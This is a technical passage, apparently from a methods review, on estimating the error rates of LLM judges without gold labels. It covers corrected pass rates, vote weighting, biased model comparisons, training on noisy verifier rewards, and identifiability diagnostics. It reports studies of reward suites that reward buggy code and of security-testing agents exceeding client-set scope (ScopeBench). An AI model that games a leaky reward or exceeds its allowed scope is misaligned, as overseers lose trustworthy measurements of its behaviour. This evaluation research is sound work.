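Many current judges are well above chance on standard benchmarks. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgments. They report Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement with human labels beyond what chance would produce, divided by the largest possible value of that excess. For a judge with acceptance rate μ, this works out as

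κ = 2π(1 − π)J / [π(1 − μ) + μ(1 − π)]

When the two classes are equally common, κ equals J. On JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers, κ ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The weakest judges there were poor but better than chance. On the other two benchmarks, no judge scored below 0.37.

κ falls when one class is rare, so a low κ does not always mean a low J. A judge with a 5% error rate on each class has J = 0.9, but if only 2% of items are acceptable, its κ is 0.41. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out κ because its validation sets are deliberately unbalanced. On one of them, raw agreement among the human annotators was 98%.

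Judges can also do well on specialized tasks. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three models' judgments with a human consensus on the safety of chatbot responses to users showing signs of psychosis. The average κ was between 0.56 and 0.75, although one model's κ was only 0.34 on one criterion.

Near-chance judging seems to depend at least as much on the task as on the model. With the answer key, five of the seven models in Zhang and Martinez's study had J above 0.8 on the balanced split. On the harder split without the key, all seven, including the 32-billion-parameter model, had J between −0.32 and −0.10. That sample had only about 24 right answers, so each J has a standard error of roughly 0.12 and some of the values are compatible with chance. At least five of the seven settings with a small positive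 J involved the one-billion-parameter model, which was weak even with the key.

Showing the judge someone else's decision may have a similar effect. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) studied the task of deciding whether entries in two databases, such as a film and the series it belongs to, refer to the same thing. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 saw a system's decision, "match" or "non-match", and scored from 0 to 10 how well the evidence justified it. On two of three datasets, the AUC for telling correct decisions from incorrect ones was between 0.14 and 0.53. For a judge with only two verdicts, AUC equals (1 + J)/2, so this range would correspond to J between −0.72 and 0.06. Telling the judges to reason through the evidence in eight steps did not solve the problem.

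Other results in the same study make this failure less certain. On 102 pairs that both authors scored by hand, the three models agreed closely with the human consensus (κ between 0.74 and 0.87). The models gave higher scores to non-match decisions than to match decisions, which Ravideshik and Kejriwal treat as a warning sign. But they drew the non-match pairs at random, so nearly all of those decisions were correct, while the match decisions included the systems' real mistakes. A good judge would therefore show the same gap. On some datasets, the models did much better when they predicted the match themselves without seeing a decision, though that is a different task.

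Repeated verdicts can mislead even when a judge is better than chance. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated their queries, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, the highest in the study. It also had the strongest tendency to favor an answer because of its position in the pair, and its κ on JudgeBench was only 0.29. If its JudgeBench verdicts are as consistent across repeats, a model that treats the repeats as independent would estimate the judge's J at close to 1.

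## What goes wrong in decisions built on the estimates

People use estimates of a judge's error rates to correct a pass rate, weight judges' votes, choose between two models, or decide whether verdicts are good enough to train on. When the judge is near chance, the estimates are unreliable, and each use leads to a different kind of mistake.

### Corrected pass rates

A judge with 45% error rates accepts 45% of the answers from a system that is always wrong and 55% from one that is always right. Its raw acceptance rate, p, therefore has to be corrected before it means anything. The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening, rearranges the equation for the acceptance rate, p = (1 − Sp) + πJ:

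π = (p + Sp − 1)/J

Lee and colleagues apply this formula to language-model judges. The formula multiplies a small error in p by 1/J, in Se by −π/J, and in Sp by (1 − π)/J.

In the running example, π = 30%, J = 0.1 and p = 0.48. If the observed p is 0.50 instead, the corrected pass rate is 50%, and if it is 0.46, the corrected rate is 10%. With p at 0.48, overestimating Sp by 0.02 gives a corrected rate of 42%, and overestimating Se by 0.02 gives 25%.

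Ordinary sampling error can easily be this large. With 1,000 answers and exactly known error rates, the corrected rate has a standard error of 16 percentage points at J = 0.1, compared with 2 points at J = 0.8. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the correction's large-sample variance, which is proportional to 1/J² apart from the ordinary sampling terms. The result requires J to be nonzero.

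Errors of this size often push the corrected rate below 0 or above 1, and clipping it to that range hides the problem. Suppose that only 10% of answers are right and the judge's error rates are known to be 45%. The corrected rate is then negative in about 26% of samples of 1,000 answers. A pass rate of −12% is obviously impossible, but clipping changes it to 0%, which readers can mistake for a finding about the system.

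Clipping can determine a published figure even when the judge is good. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents running security tests stay within the limits a client sets. An automatic check catches some violations, and a language-model judge reads the remaining transcripts and flags others. For one agent, the judge flagged 16 of 172 transcripts, or 9.3%. Its estimated specificity was 90.5%, so it should wrongly flag 9.5% of clean transcripts, which is slightly higher than its overall flag rate. The corrected violation rate is therefore −0.2%, which clipping raises to zero, so the correction treats all 16 flags as false alarms.

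The same judge had a measured specificity of 65.4% on an earlier calibration set. With that value, the formula would have given a corrected rate of zero for six of the eight agents. Those zeros are hard to believe, because an expert who reviewed 50 flagged transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts confirmed 36 as violations. Caldwell and colleagues use the corrected rates only as a sensitivity analysis.

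When Se and Sp come from a latent-class fit without gold labels, putting them into the formula doesn't check the fitted prevalence. The formula rearranges an equation that the fit already satisfies, so a match is no evidence that the fit is right. The earlier candidates with prevalences of 30%, 90% and 99.1% all reproduce p = 0.48, and the formula returns each candidate's own prevalence from its error rates.

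These candidates' error rates give different corrected pass rates on new data. If the judge accepts 46% of the next batch, those rates are 10%, 77% and 95%.

### Combining votes

The best way to combine independent verdicts from several judges on the same item is to add their log-odds. The sum starts at log(π/(1 − π)). Each acceptance adds log(Se/(1 − Sp)) for the judge who gave it, and each rejection adds log((1 − Se)/Sp). A positive total means the item is more likely right than wrong.

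A judge's vote moves the log-odds of an item's label up or down by 2.2 if the judge is right on 90% of items of each kind, by 1.5 if the judge is right on 82%, and by zero if the judge is at chance. A perfect judge's vote has infinite weight and overrules all the others.

The weights therefore depend on numbers that a weak judge can make impossible to estimate. In the earlier panel with judge 1 at chance, very different sets of error rates for judges 2 and 3 produced the same verdicts. The table shows what four of those sets imply about individual items.

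| Fitted solution | Probability of right if both accept | Probability of right if judge 2 accepts and judge 3 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges 90% accurate | 99% | 50% |
| Judge 2 perfect, judge 3 82% accurate | 100% | 100% |
| Judge 3 perfect, judge 2 82% accurate | 100% | 0% |
| Prevalence 45%, both judges with 13.8% false acceptances and 5.8% false rejections | 97% | 27% |

When judges 2 and 3 disagree, the weighted vote can be a tie or favor either judge with complete certainty, depending on which solution the program returns. These two judges disagree on 18% of items. If judge 3 is perfect but the program returns the solution in which judge 2 is perfect, the weighted vote gets every one of those items wrong and reports complete confidence in each.

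Shared errors can do similar damage even when the fit is unambiguous. In the earlier panel of two weak judges with correlated errors and one good judge, a model that assumed independence rated the weak judges higher than the good one. With the resulting weights, the weak judges outvote the good judge whenever they agree, and the panel is right on 71% of items, compared with 90% for the good judge alone.

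### Comparing models

Someone choosing between two models may not need their exact pass rates. If the judge has the same error rates on both models' answers, subtracting one acceptance rate from the other leaves

p_A − p_B = J(π_A − π_B)

The better model has the higher acceptance rate whenever J is positive, however weak the judge, but if J is negative, the worse model has the higher rate in every comparison. A fit that returns the label-swapped solution also reverses every corrected gap, because it divides by a J with the wrong sign.

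A weak judge also makes a gap between two models' accuracy hard to detect. If one model is 50% accurate and the other 45%, the gap is two standard errors with gold labels on 800 answers from each. With a judge at J = 0.1, the acceptance rates differ by only half a percentage point, and it takes 80,000 answers from each model for that difference to reach two standard errors.

Leaderboards often compare many models by asking judges which of two answers is better. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* estimates a quality score for each model and a discrimination parameter for each judge, so unreliable judges count for less. It warns that if the aggregation model is wrong, more data can make a ranking "more confidently wrong". Across several benchmarks, the method matched human preferences better than unweighted methods did.

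In such a model, a judge's preference usually depends on its discrimination multiplied by the difference between the two scores. A judge near chance does little harm here, because one informative judge that compares all the models is enough to order them. But reversing the sign of every score and every discrimination leaves all the preferences unchanged, so the verdicts alone cannot determine which end of the leaderboard is the top.

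A more serious problem arises when the judge treats the two models' answers differently. Suppose both models are 70% accurate. On model A, the judge wrongly rejects 45% of right answers and wrongly accepts 45% of wrong ones. On model B, it wrongly rejects only 40% of right answers, and its other error rate is the same. It then accepts 52% of A's answers and 55.5% of B's. Dividing this 3.5-point difference by A's J of 0.1 gives B a false lead of 35 points. If J were 0.8, the same difference would give a false lead of about 4 points.

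Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the general formula. If someone measures the error rates on model B and applies them to model A, A's corrected pass rate is off by

[π_A(Se_A − Se_B) − (1 − π_A)(Sp_A − Sp_B)]/J_B

This error is in the assumption, so a larger sample does not reduce it. Fiedler also shows that, when error rates are shared, any estimator that recovers the true gap from acceptance rates must divide by J.

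In simulations with a true gap of 5 points between two models, Fiedler set J to 0.3 for one model and increased it for the other. When the difference in J reached 0.3, the corrected comparison was more biased than the raw one, and its 95% intervals contained the true gap less often.

Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two larger models, serving as judges, saw each question and the model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key determined which answers were actually correct. Fiedler used one third of the questions to measure the judges' error rates and the rest for testing. The shared version of the correction used error rates measured only on Qwen's answers, as might happen if Qwen were an established model with labels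 and Gemma a new one without them.

The biology questions gave these results, with gaps in percentage points and 95% intervals in parentheses:

| | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| J on Qwen 2.5's answers | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| True gap, Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Gap in raw acceptance rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
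| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. Mistral Large rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's right answers but only 1% of Qwen's. Fiedler's formula, applied to the measured rates, predicts that this mismatch would lower Gemma 3's corrected accuracy by about 46 points. The estimate was actually 52 points too low, at 24% instead of 77%.

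Measuring the error rates separately removed the false certainty, but the intervals were then too wide to be useful. An estimator that relied more directly on gold labels from each model got the sign right but estimated the gap at about 14 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and ΔJ, all with confidence intervals, before trusting a corrected comparison. In biology, both diagnostics would have revealed a problem, because J was near zero for Gemma 3 and the intervals for ΔJ excluded zero. However, a corrected comparison can be wrong even when both diagnostics look acceptable. On the mathematics questions, J was between 0.40 and 0.67 and the intervals for ΔJ included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points under the two judges, with intervals that excluded the true gap of +0.3.

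These diagnostics also need gold labels. Hui and Walter's design needs only verdicts, but it assumes that error rates are the same in both populations. The biology results violate that assumption if an analyst treats the two models' answers as the two populations.

### Training on the verdicts

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. The verifier can be a set of software tests or another language model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average for answers to the same prompt.

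Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show why J matters so much here. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection 0, right answers earn J more than wrong ones on average. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ. In the simplest version of the model, the share of wrong answers to a prompt, w, then changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η(J/σ)w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. In this model, noise slows learning without changing where it ends, as long as J stays above zero.

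The result assumes that a verdict depends only on whether the answer is right, that the training steps are small, and that the model already produces some right answers. The equation also leaves out the randomness of small groups of answers and any penalty for moving away from the original model. With such a penalty, training settles at an intermediate point, which is better than the original model if J is positive and worse if J is negative.

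Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with the test suite's verdicts corrupted at random. They measured accuracy on 594 other problems after 1,410 steps, averaging five runs per condition. The untrained model solved about 12.8%.

| J | False acceptance | False rejection | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
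| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction changed around J = 0, as predicted. The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than expected for such a small J. Rad and colleagues think one cause may be that failing models wrote longer answers, which the training software cut off and scored as zero. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy verifiers would eventually have matched the perfect one.

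J does not determine the speed by itself, as the two rows with J = 0.3 show. For a prompt on which 13% of answers are right, the equation predicts learning more than twice as fast with 70% false rejections as with 70% false acceptances. When most answers are wrong, frequent false acceptances make the rewards vary much more, which increases σ.

Anyone about to train on a judge's verdicts needs to know the sign of J, which they can't determine from unlabeled verdicts. They also can't assume it is positive, because J was zero or negative in some of Zhang and Martinez's settings.

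Even a correct estimate of J can be misleading if it pools different prompts. Suppose that a model gets 90% of its answers right on easy prompts and 10% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A judge ignores the answers and accepts 80% of them on easy prompts and 20% on hard ones. Across all prompts, it accepts 74% of right answers and 26% of wrong ones, so J = 0.48, even though J = 0 within each prompt. GRPO compares answers only within a prompt, so this judge's rewards give it no information about which answers are right.

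Real verifiers also differ from the one in the experiment in that they repeat their mistakes. A test suite that misses a bug rewards the same faulty program every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the effect of such mistakes with a preregistered main analysis. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 programming tasks, rewarding it with either the original tests, about three per task, or a set of about 105 extra tests per task. There were five runs of 400 steps with each set of tests.

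On 292 other tasks, the model trained on the original tests scored 0.20 percentage points lower. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. Yet the original tests gave 8.4 points more reward during training. Someone tracking only the reward would have overestimated the model's ability, although training had done little measurable harm.

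Zhang places this result on the J > 0 side of Rad and colleagues' boundary, since the original tests still separate right programs from wrong ones on average. It is therefore reassuring about a lenient verifier but not about one near chance. Even here, the average hid large differences between tasks. On tasks that an audit before training had marked as leaky, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the other tasks. (Some of those failures came from faults in the extra tests. Zhang's later audit confirmed real bugs in about 48% of all such programs.)

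In about 12% of the groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program failed the stricter extra tests, so training on those groups favored only failing programs. Zhang found no sign that the problem grew during training, in this model or in two others from different developers. But Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic false acceptances had effects ranging from stalled learning to collapse. The effect depended on the pattern of errors rather than their overall rate.

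### Decisions that survive

A decision is safe from this ambiguity if every set of parameter values that fits the verdicts leads to the same choice. In the panel with judge 1 at chance, an item that judges 2 and 3 both accept is at least 95% likely to be right under every solution in which those two judges are better than chance. Accepting it is safe, and so is rejecting an item that both reject. Judges 2 and 3 agree on 82% of items, and only the other 18% need more information.

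The same panel limits the prevalence to between 39% and 61%, which is enough for a decision that requires at least 30% of answers to be right, but not for one that requires at least 50%. The single judge with J = 0.1 isn't enough for either decision, because almost any prevalence fits its acceptance rate and covariance.

The set of solutions has to include every model the analyst cannot rule out. Dropping judge 1 from the panel looks safe if the judges' errors are conditionally independent, but not if judges 2 and 3 may share errors, because judge 1 could then be the perfect one.

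Acceptance rates can rank two models correctly even when they give the wrong size for the gap between them. If J is positive and the error rates are the same for both models, the model with the higher acceptance rate is better, apart from sampling error. The true gap is also at least as large as the gap in acceptance rates, because J cannot exceed 1. If the error rates may differ between the models, the ranking still holds when the gap in acceptance rates is larger than the biggest difference in either error rate. The biology comparison fails this test under Mistral Large, because the acceptance rates differed by 13 points and the false rejection rates by 24.

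A judge's verdicts alone are never enough to establish that training on them is safe, because they cannot determine the sign of J. The trainer needs some other reason to believe that the judge is better than chance, both on individual prompts and on average.

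## Warning signs in the unlabelled verdicts

An analyst without gold labels can find out whether a set of verdicts contains enough information to estimate the error rates. The easiest check uses only the covariances between judges and is done before fitting any model. Most other checks examine a fitted model, and all of these can miss errors that the judges share. Testing for shared errors requires at least four judges and still misses some.

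### Covariances and their standard errors

The closed-form solution for three judges divides by covariances, so those covariances need to be clearly different from zero. If two judges' verdicts were unrelated, their estimated covariance over N items would have a standard error of about

√(μ₁(1 − μ₁) × μ₂(1 − μ₂) / N)

Dividing the estimated covariance by this number gives a z-score. Suppose that 40% of the items are right, judges 1 and 2 both have J = 0.7, judge 3 has J = 0.1, and each judge accepts half of the items. The table gives the expected z-scores. In a real sample, each z-score would vary by about 1.

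| Pair | Covariance | z-score with 500 items | z-score with 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges 1 and 2 | 0.1176 | 10.5 | 47 |
| Judges 1 and 3 | 0.0168 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| Judges 2 and 3 | 0.0168 | 1.5 | 6.7 |

The next step is to check whether each judge has a clearly correlated pair among the others. Judge 3 does, because judges 1 and 2 are strongly correlated. With 500 items, the estimate of J₃ has a standard error of about 0.06, which is small enough to show that judge 3 is weak. Judges 1 and 2 have no such pair, because the covariance needed for each has a z-score of only 1.5.

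Ignoring this can produce large errors in the estimated J values. If the first weak covariance comes out half a standard error too high and the second half a standard error too low, their ratio is 2 instead of 1. Judge 1 then appears twice as good as judge 2, with J values of 0.99 and 0.49 if the estimated prevalence is still 40%. Covariance errors of this size are common. With 10,000 items, errors of half a standard error in the same directions give J values of 0.75 and 0.65.

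A z-score of 2 is therefore too low a threshold. It suggests that a covariance is not zero, but the relative error in the covariance is still 1/z, or one half. The prevalence also depends on the third moment, t, which this check leaves out. In this panel, sampling error in t alone gives the prevalence a standard error of about 20 percentage points with 500 items and 4 or 5 points with 10,000.

Mediocre judges can pass if there are enough items. In *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2024) trained small neural networks to classify census records by employment status, giving each network its own training data and features to keep their errors nearly independent. On 20,000 records, three of the networks had J values of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.40. The published counts give z-scores between 7.5 and 12.3. The closed-form estimate of the rarer class's share is 8.9%, close to the true 10.0%,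 while the majority vote gives 17.9%.

Bonald and Combes's rule of using the most strongly correlated pair gives a nonzero estimate even if that pair's covariance is mostly noise. Larger panels have more pairs to choose from, and the largest of many noisy covariances tends to be too large. If all ten judges on a panel were at chance, at least one of the 45 pairs would have a covariance more than two standard errors from zero in about 88% of samples. Requiring 3.3 standard errors reduces that to under 5%. Alternatively, the analyst can choose the pair using half of the items and measure its covariance on the other half.

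With two judges and two populations, the same check applies to how much each judge's acceptance rate differs between the populations, because the solution for this case divides by those differences.

### Several starting points and the profile likelihood

Fitting the model from many starting points can also reveal the problem. *Identifiability* (Cole, 2017) gives an example from ecology, a model of yearly lapwing counts. Two of its parameters, the survival rate of young birds and the number of young per adult, affect the counts only through their product. One starting point gave estimates of 0.51 and 1.64, and another gave 0.27 and 3.16. Both runs gave the same log-likelihood, −180.27, and the same estimate of adult survival, 0.58.

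Repeated runs of a latent class model can give different estimates for two reasons, which Berzofsky and Biemer (2012) distinguish in *Weak Identifiability in Latent Class Analysis*. If the runs end with different likelihoods, some have stopped at local peaks, and the remedy is to keep the run with the highest likelihood. If they reach the same likelihood with different estimates, the model is weakly identifiable, and that remedy doesn't work because no run is better than the others. In one of their simulations, the fits were stable with 500 or more people, but with 100 people, repeated runs reached the same maximum likelihood with different estimates.

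Two solutions that differ only by a label swap are equivalent, so the analyst should make the labels consistent across runs before comparing them. The program also needs a strict stopping rule, because EM can stop almost where it started when the judge is near chance.

The profile likelihood is more systematic. The analyst fixes the prevalence at a series of values from 0 to 1, finds the best-fitting error rates for each one, and plots the resulting log-likelihood. A sharp peak means that a narrow range of prevalences fits the verdicts much better than other values do. The conventional 95% interval contains every prevalence whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the peak.

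If the 500 items in the panel above produce exactly the expected frequencies, setting J₃ to zero lowers the log-likelihood by only 1.65. Every prevalence from 32% to 68% then fits equally well, so the profile is nearly flat over that range. With 10,000 items, setting J₃ to zero lowers the log-likelihood by 33, and the flat stretch disappears. For the earlier single judge with J = 0.1 and 10,000 items, the profile falls by only about 1.1 from its peak to its lowest point, so the 95% interval for the prevalence runs from 0 to 100%. The 1.92 threshold is unreliable near chance, so the curve's shape is more informative than the exact ends of the interval.

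### The smallest eigenvalue

With several parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix. Each eigenvalue gives the curvature of the log-likelihood in one direction, meaning one combination of changes to the parameters. If an eigenvalue is zero, moving the parameters in that direction has no first-order effect on the fit.

Cole divides all the eigenvalues by the largest and counts how many are clearly above zero. For the lapwing model, the results are 1, 0.034 and 0.00000004, so the data can determine only two quantities. The suggested cut-off is the number of parameters multiplied by the numerical error in the matrix. Standard errors alone are less reliable, because rounding can turn a zero eigenvalue into a tiny positive one. One run of the lapwing model gave a standard error of 45 for a survival probability, and the other could not compute one.

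A weak judge is harder to classify than the lapwing model because its smallest eigenvalue is small but not zero. For the single judge with J = 0.1 and a prevalence of 30%, the smallest eigenvalue is about two millionths of the largest, so the judge would pass with a cut-off of one millionth but fail with a cut-off of ten millionths. This ratio also changes if the program works with log-odds instead of probabilities.

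The directions with small eigenvalues show which estimates are affected. If judge 3 in the panel were exactly at chance, two of the seven eigenvalues would be zero. Moving in those two directions would change the prevalence and the error rates of judges 1 and 2, but not judge 3's error rates.

Some software tests identifiability from the model's equations instead of the data. One method that Cole describes computes the rank of a matrix of derivatives at five random parameter values and uses the highest rank. A latent-class model with three verdicts per item passes this test, because random values almost never put a judge exactly at chance. The test can therefore detect a badly designed study, but not a weak judge.

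Curvature is also a local measure, so the eigenvalues can look reassuring at the wrong solution. With 10,000 items, the curvature at the single judge's true values gives the prevalence a standard error of 250 percentage points, an obvious warning. The earlier rival solution, with a prevalence of 99.1%, predicts almost the same counts, but the curvature there gives a standard error of only about 3 points.

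### Comparing the posterior with the prior

In a Bayesian analysis, a posterior that looks like the prior suggests that the verdicts added little information. Cole attributes this definition of weak identifiability to *Latent class model diagnosis* (Garrett and Zeger, 2000) and gives a rule of thumb that flags a parameter if its prior and posterior overlap by more than 35%. The overlap is the area under the lower of the two density curves at each point, so it is 100% for identical curves and 0% for curves that never meet. *Population estimates of Bornean orang-utans using Bayesian analysis* applies the same rule to estimates from a wildlife survey.

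The rule works for the single judge with J = 0.1. If the data determine only the acceptance rate and the covariance, the overlap for the prevalence is about 84% under flat priors. With a Beta(9, 1) prior on the prevalence, it is still about 79%, although the posterior is much narrower.

The 35% threshold is arbitrary, however. In the lapwing model, the two parameters that cannot be separated had overlaps of 38% and 49%, compared with 8% for adult survival. One of them only just exceeded the threshold, even though the data cannot identify it. Its posterior differed from its prior because the data fix the product of the two parameters, which rules out some values of each. Cole also warns that an identifiable parameter can have a large overlap if its prior is accurate.

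Refitting the model under different priors avoids the need for a threshold. Under three sets of priors, the lapwing model's estimates of the number of young per adult were 2.32, 2.78 and 1.63, while its estimate of adult survival was 0.63 each time. An analyst of judges would vary the priors on both the error rates and the prevalence, because a prior that favors accurate judges can also affect the estimated prevalence.

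Plotting the whole posterior also helps. Cerullo, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of dichotomous and ordinal tests with an imperfect gold standard*, note that a non-identifiable model may estimate a medical test's sensitivity as both 0.20 and 0.80. Label swapping alone can produce this pattern, since it turns a test with sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 into one with both at 0.2. The posterior mean could then be near 0.5, a value that neither solution supports.

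A related method, data cloning, refits the model to K identical copies of the data. If a parameter is identifiable, its posterior variance should shrink to about 1/K of its original value. In Cole's practical exercise, data cloning wrongly indicated that the number of young per adult was identifiable. Another problem with a weak judge is that every copy repeats the same sampling error, so the posterior can narrow around a wrong value.

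### Simulated data and test inversion

The analyst can treat the fitted values as the truth, simulate verdicts from them, and refit the model to each simulated data set. If the refits differ widely from the values that generated the data, the original estimates are unreliable. Cole describes a version with one large simulated data set, which suits models that are not identifiable at all, but for a weak judge the simulated samples should be the same size as the real one. With 25 million simulated items, the refit would recover the single judge's prevalence fairly well, and the check would miss the problem. In the panel with 500 items, exactly one of the two weak covariances is negative in about 10% of samples, and the equations then have no valid solution.

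An alternative that takes less computation is to resample the items and recompute only the moments. The bootstrap fails for the estimates themselves near chance, but Feller and colleagues point out that it remains valid for the sample variance and skew. In their job-training example, the variance was too small to be consistent with any gap between the groups in 65% of resamples, and the skew was negative in 12%. The data therefore contained little information about the size of the gap, although its sign was less doubtful. For a judge, the corresponding figures are how often c is negative and how often t changes sign across resamples.

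Feller and colleagues used a method called the grid bootstrap to obtain intervals by testing one possible gap at a time. For each gap on a list, the program simulates many data sets and measures how far each set's variance and skew are from the values expected for that gap. It then measures the same distance for the real data. If fewer than 5% of the simulated data sets are at least as far away as the real data, the analyst rejects that gap. The remaining gaps form a 95% confidence set. When the distance accounts for the moments' sampling errors, a chi-square distribution gives nearly the same answer without simulation.

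The confidence set may be in separate pieces if two distant ranges of values both fit. Feller and colleagues advise caution in using the value with the highest p-value as a point estimate, because that estimate can still be zero or have the wrong sign.

For one judge with three verdicts per item, the grid has to cover the prevalence and both error rates. A prevalence stays in the set if it passes with at least one pair of error rates. In the J = 0.1 example with 10,000 items, every prevalence from 0 to 100% stays in when the observed frequencies exactly match the expected ones. A full grid over the seven unknowns of a three-judge panel would be far too large, so the analyst would have to search for the best-fitting error rates at each prevalence.

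If test inversion rejects every value of the unknown, Feller and colleagues take this as evidence that their model is wrong. Their model has one unknown and two moments, so there may be no value that fits both. The single-judge model, however, can usually match its three moments exactly, so test inversion would seldom reveal that the judge's verdicts are correlated.

### How a judge at chance can pass

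Correlated errors can make all of these checks look good, as they did for the earlier judge at chance, which had an intraclass correlation of 0.5 and an estimated J of 0.71. The table compares it with the judge that has J = 0.1 and independent verdicts.

| | Independent verdicts, J = 0.1, 10,000 items | Correlated verdicts, J = 0, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| z-score of the covariance | 1.5 | 27 |
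| Overlap of prior and posterior for the prevalence | 84% | 12% |
| Standard error of the prevalence | 250 points | 2 points |

The useless judge looks far better, with a tenth of the items. The other checks don't help. The profile likelihood has a sharp peak, and different starting points lead to the same solution or its mirror image. Data simulated from the fitted model have independent verdicts and a J of 0.71, so refitting the model to them returns about 0.71.

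All the checks so far test whether the data determine the model's parameters. Here the data do determine them, but the model's two classes are the answers the judge tends to accept and the answers it tends to reject, whether or not those answers are correct.

When Berzofsky and Biemer simulated survey answers with correlated errors, some runs stopped at local peaks in the likelihood, but those that reached the highest likelihood all gave the same estimates. Berzofsky had shown earlier that correlated errors bias such estimates, so agreement between runs is no evidence that the estimates are correct.

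### Testing conditional independence

With enough judges, conditional independence restricts which verdict frequencies are possible, and the analyst can test those restrictions. Panels of three have no such restrictions, because they have as many unknowns as independent frequencies. UCLA's *Latent Class Scaling Analysis* gives an example with 1,692 cases and 5.4% in the smaller class, the same figures as in Walter and Irwig's study of chest X-rays. The fit has seven free parameters, a chi-square of 0.000 on zero degrees of freedom, and a p-value of 1.0000. This p-value is not evidence of conditional independence, because the fit left nothing to test.

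A three-judge fit can still fail by producing impossible probabilities, as in Klaere and Liebscher's example. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* proposes another warning sign for three judges. If their errors on a finite test are exactly independent, the true prevalence and error rates are ratios of whole numbers, so an irrational solution proves that the errors are not exactly independent. This standard is too strict for most purposes, because judges whose errors are independent in the usual, probabilistic sense nearly always show a small correlation in a finite sample.

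Four judges supply 15 frequencies for nine unknowns, which leaves six restrictions. Egami and Shin give the general count for K judges:

2ᴷ − 2K − 2

Five judges leave 20 degrees of freedom. One judge who marks each item m times leaves only m − 3, because the order of the verdicts carries no information. Two judges and two populations leave none, but adding a third judge leaves six.

Egami and Shin suggest using a parametric bootstrap to compare the observed pattern frequencies with the fitted ones. The analyst computes the deviance, a measure of the distance between the two sets of frequencies, then simulates many datasets from the fitted model, refits the model to each one, and recomputes the deviance. If the real deviance is larger than nearly all of the simulated ones, the model fits poorly. This replaces the usual chi-square table. Garrett and Zeger note that earlier work found the standard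 chi-square statistics invalid for latent-class models.

A second test compares subsets of judges. Estimates from every group of three informative judges with independent errors should agree, apart from sampling error. A panel of four judges contains four groups of three, and Egami and Shin propose a joint bootstrap test of whether their estimates differ. The analyst should first leave out any group that fails the covariance check, because a weak judge alone could make the estimates disagree.

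Both tests have trouble with weak judges. Suppose that half of the items are right, four judges all have 45% error rates, and the errors of judges 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.21. The independence model can fit the strong agreement between judges 1 and 2 by giving each a J of about 0.47 and putting judges 3 and 4 close to chance. This fit predicts a covariance of 0.0001 between judges 3 and 4, but the true value is 0.0025. With 1,000 items, the standard error is 0.008, so the test would almost never detect the difference. The difference would reach two standard errors only with more than 40,000 items.

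The tests cannot detect some shared errors, however many judges and items are used. If the judges share only the same preference for long answers as the single judge described earlier, all of the restrictions hold exactly. Egami and Shin also warn that passing the subset test does not establish conditional independence.

### Logical alarms

The last check assumes nothing about how the judges' errors are related. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two judges who disagree about an answer can't both be right. The analyst chooses a requirement, for example that every judge must be correct on more than half of the right answers and more than half of the wrong ones. A program then searches for an answer key under which all the judges meet the requirement.

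The program can check many keys at once instead of trying each one separately. For each verdict pattern, the unknown is how many items with that pattern are right. Once the total number of right answers is fixed, each judge's number of correct verdicts on either kind of item is a sum of these unknowns and known counts. A linear program, a standard method for handling linear equations and inequalities, can therefore determine whether any combination meets the requirement. The program repeats this for every possible total, and the alarm sounds if it never finds a solution.

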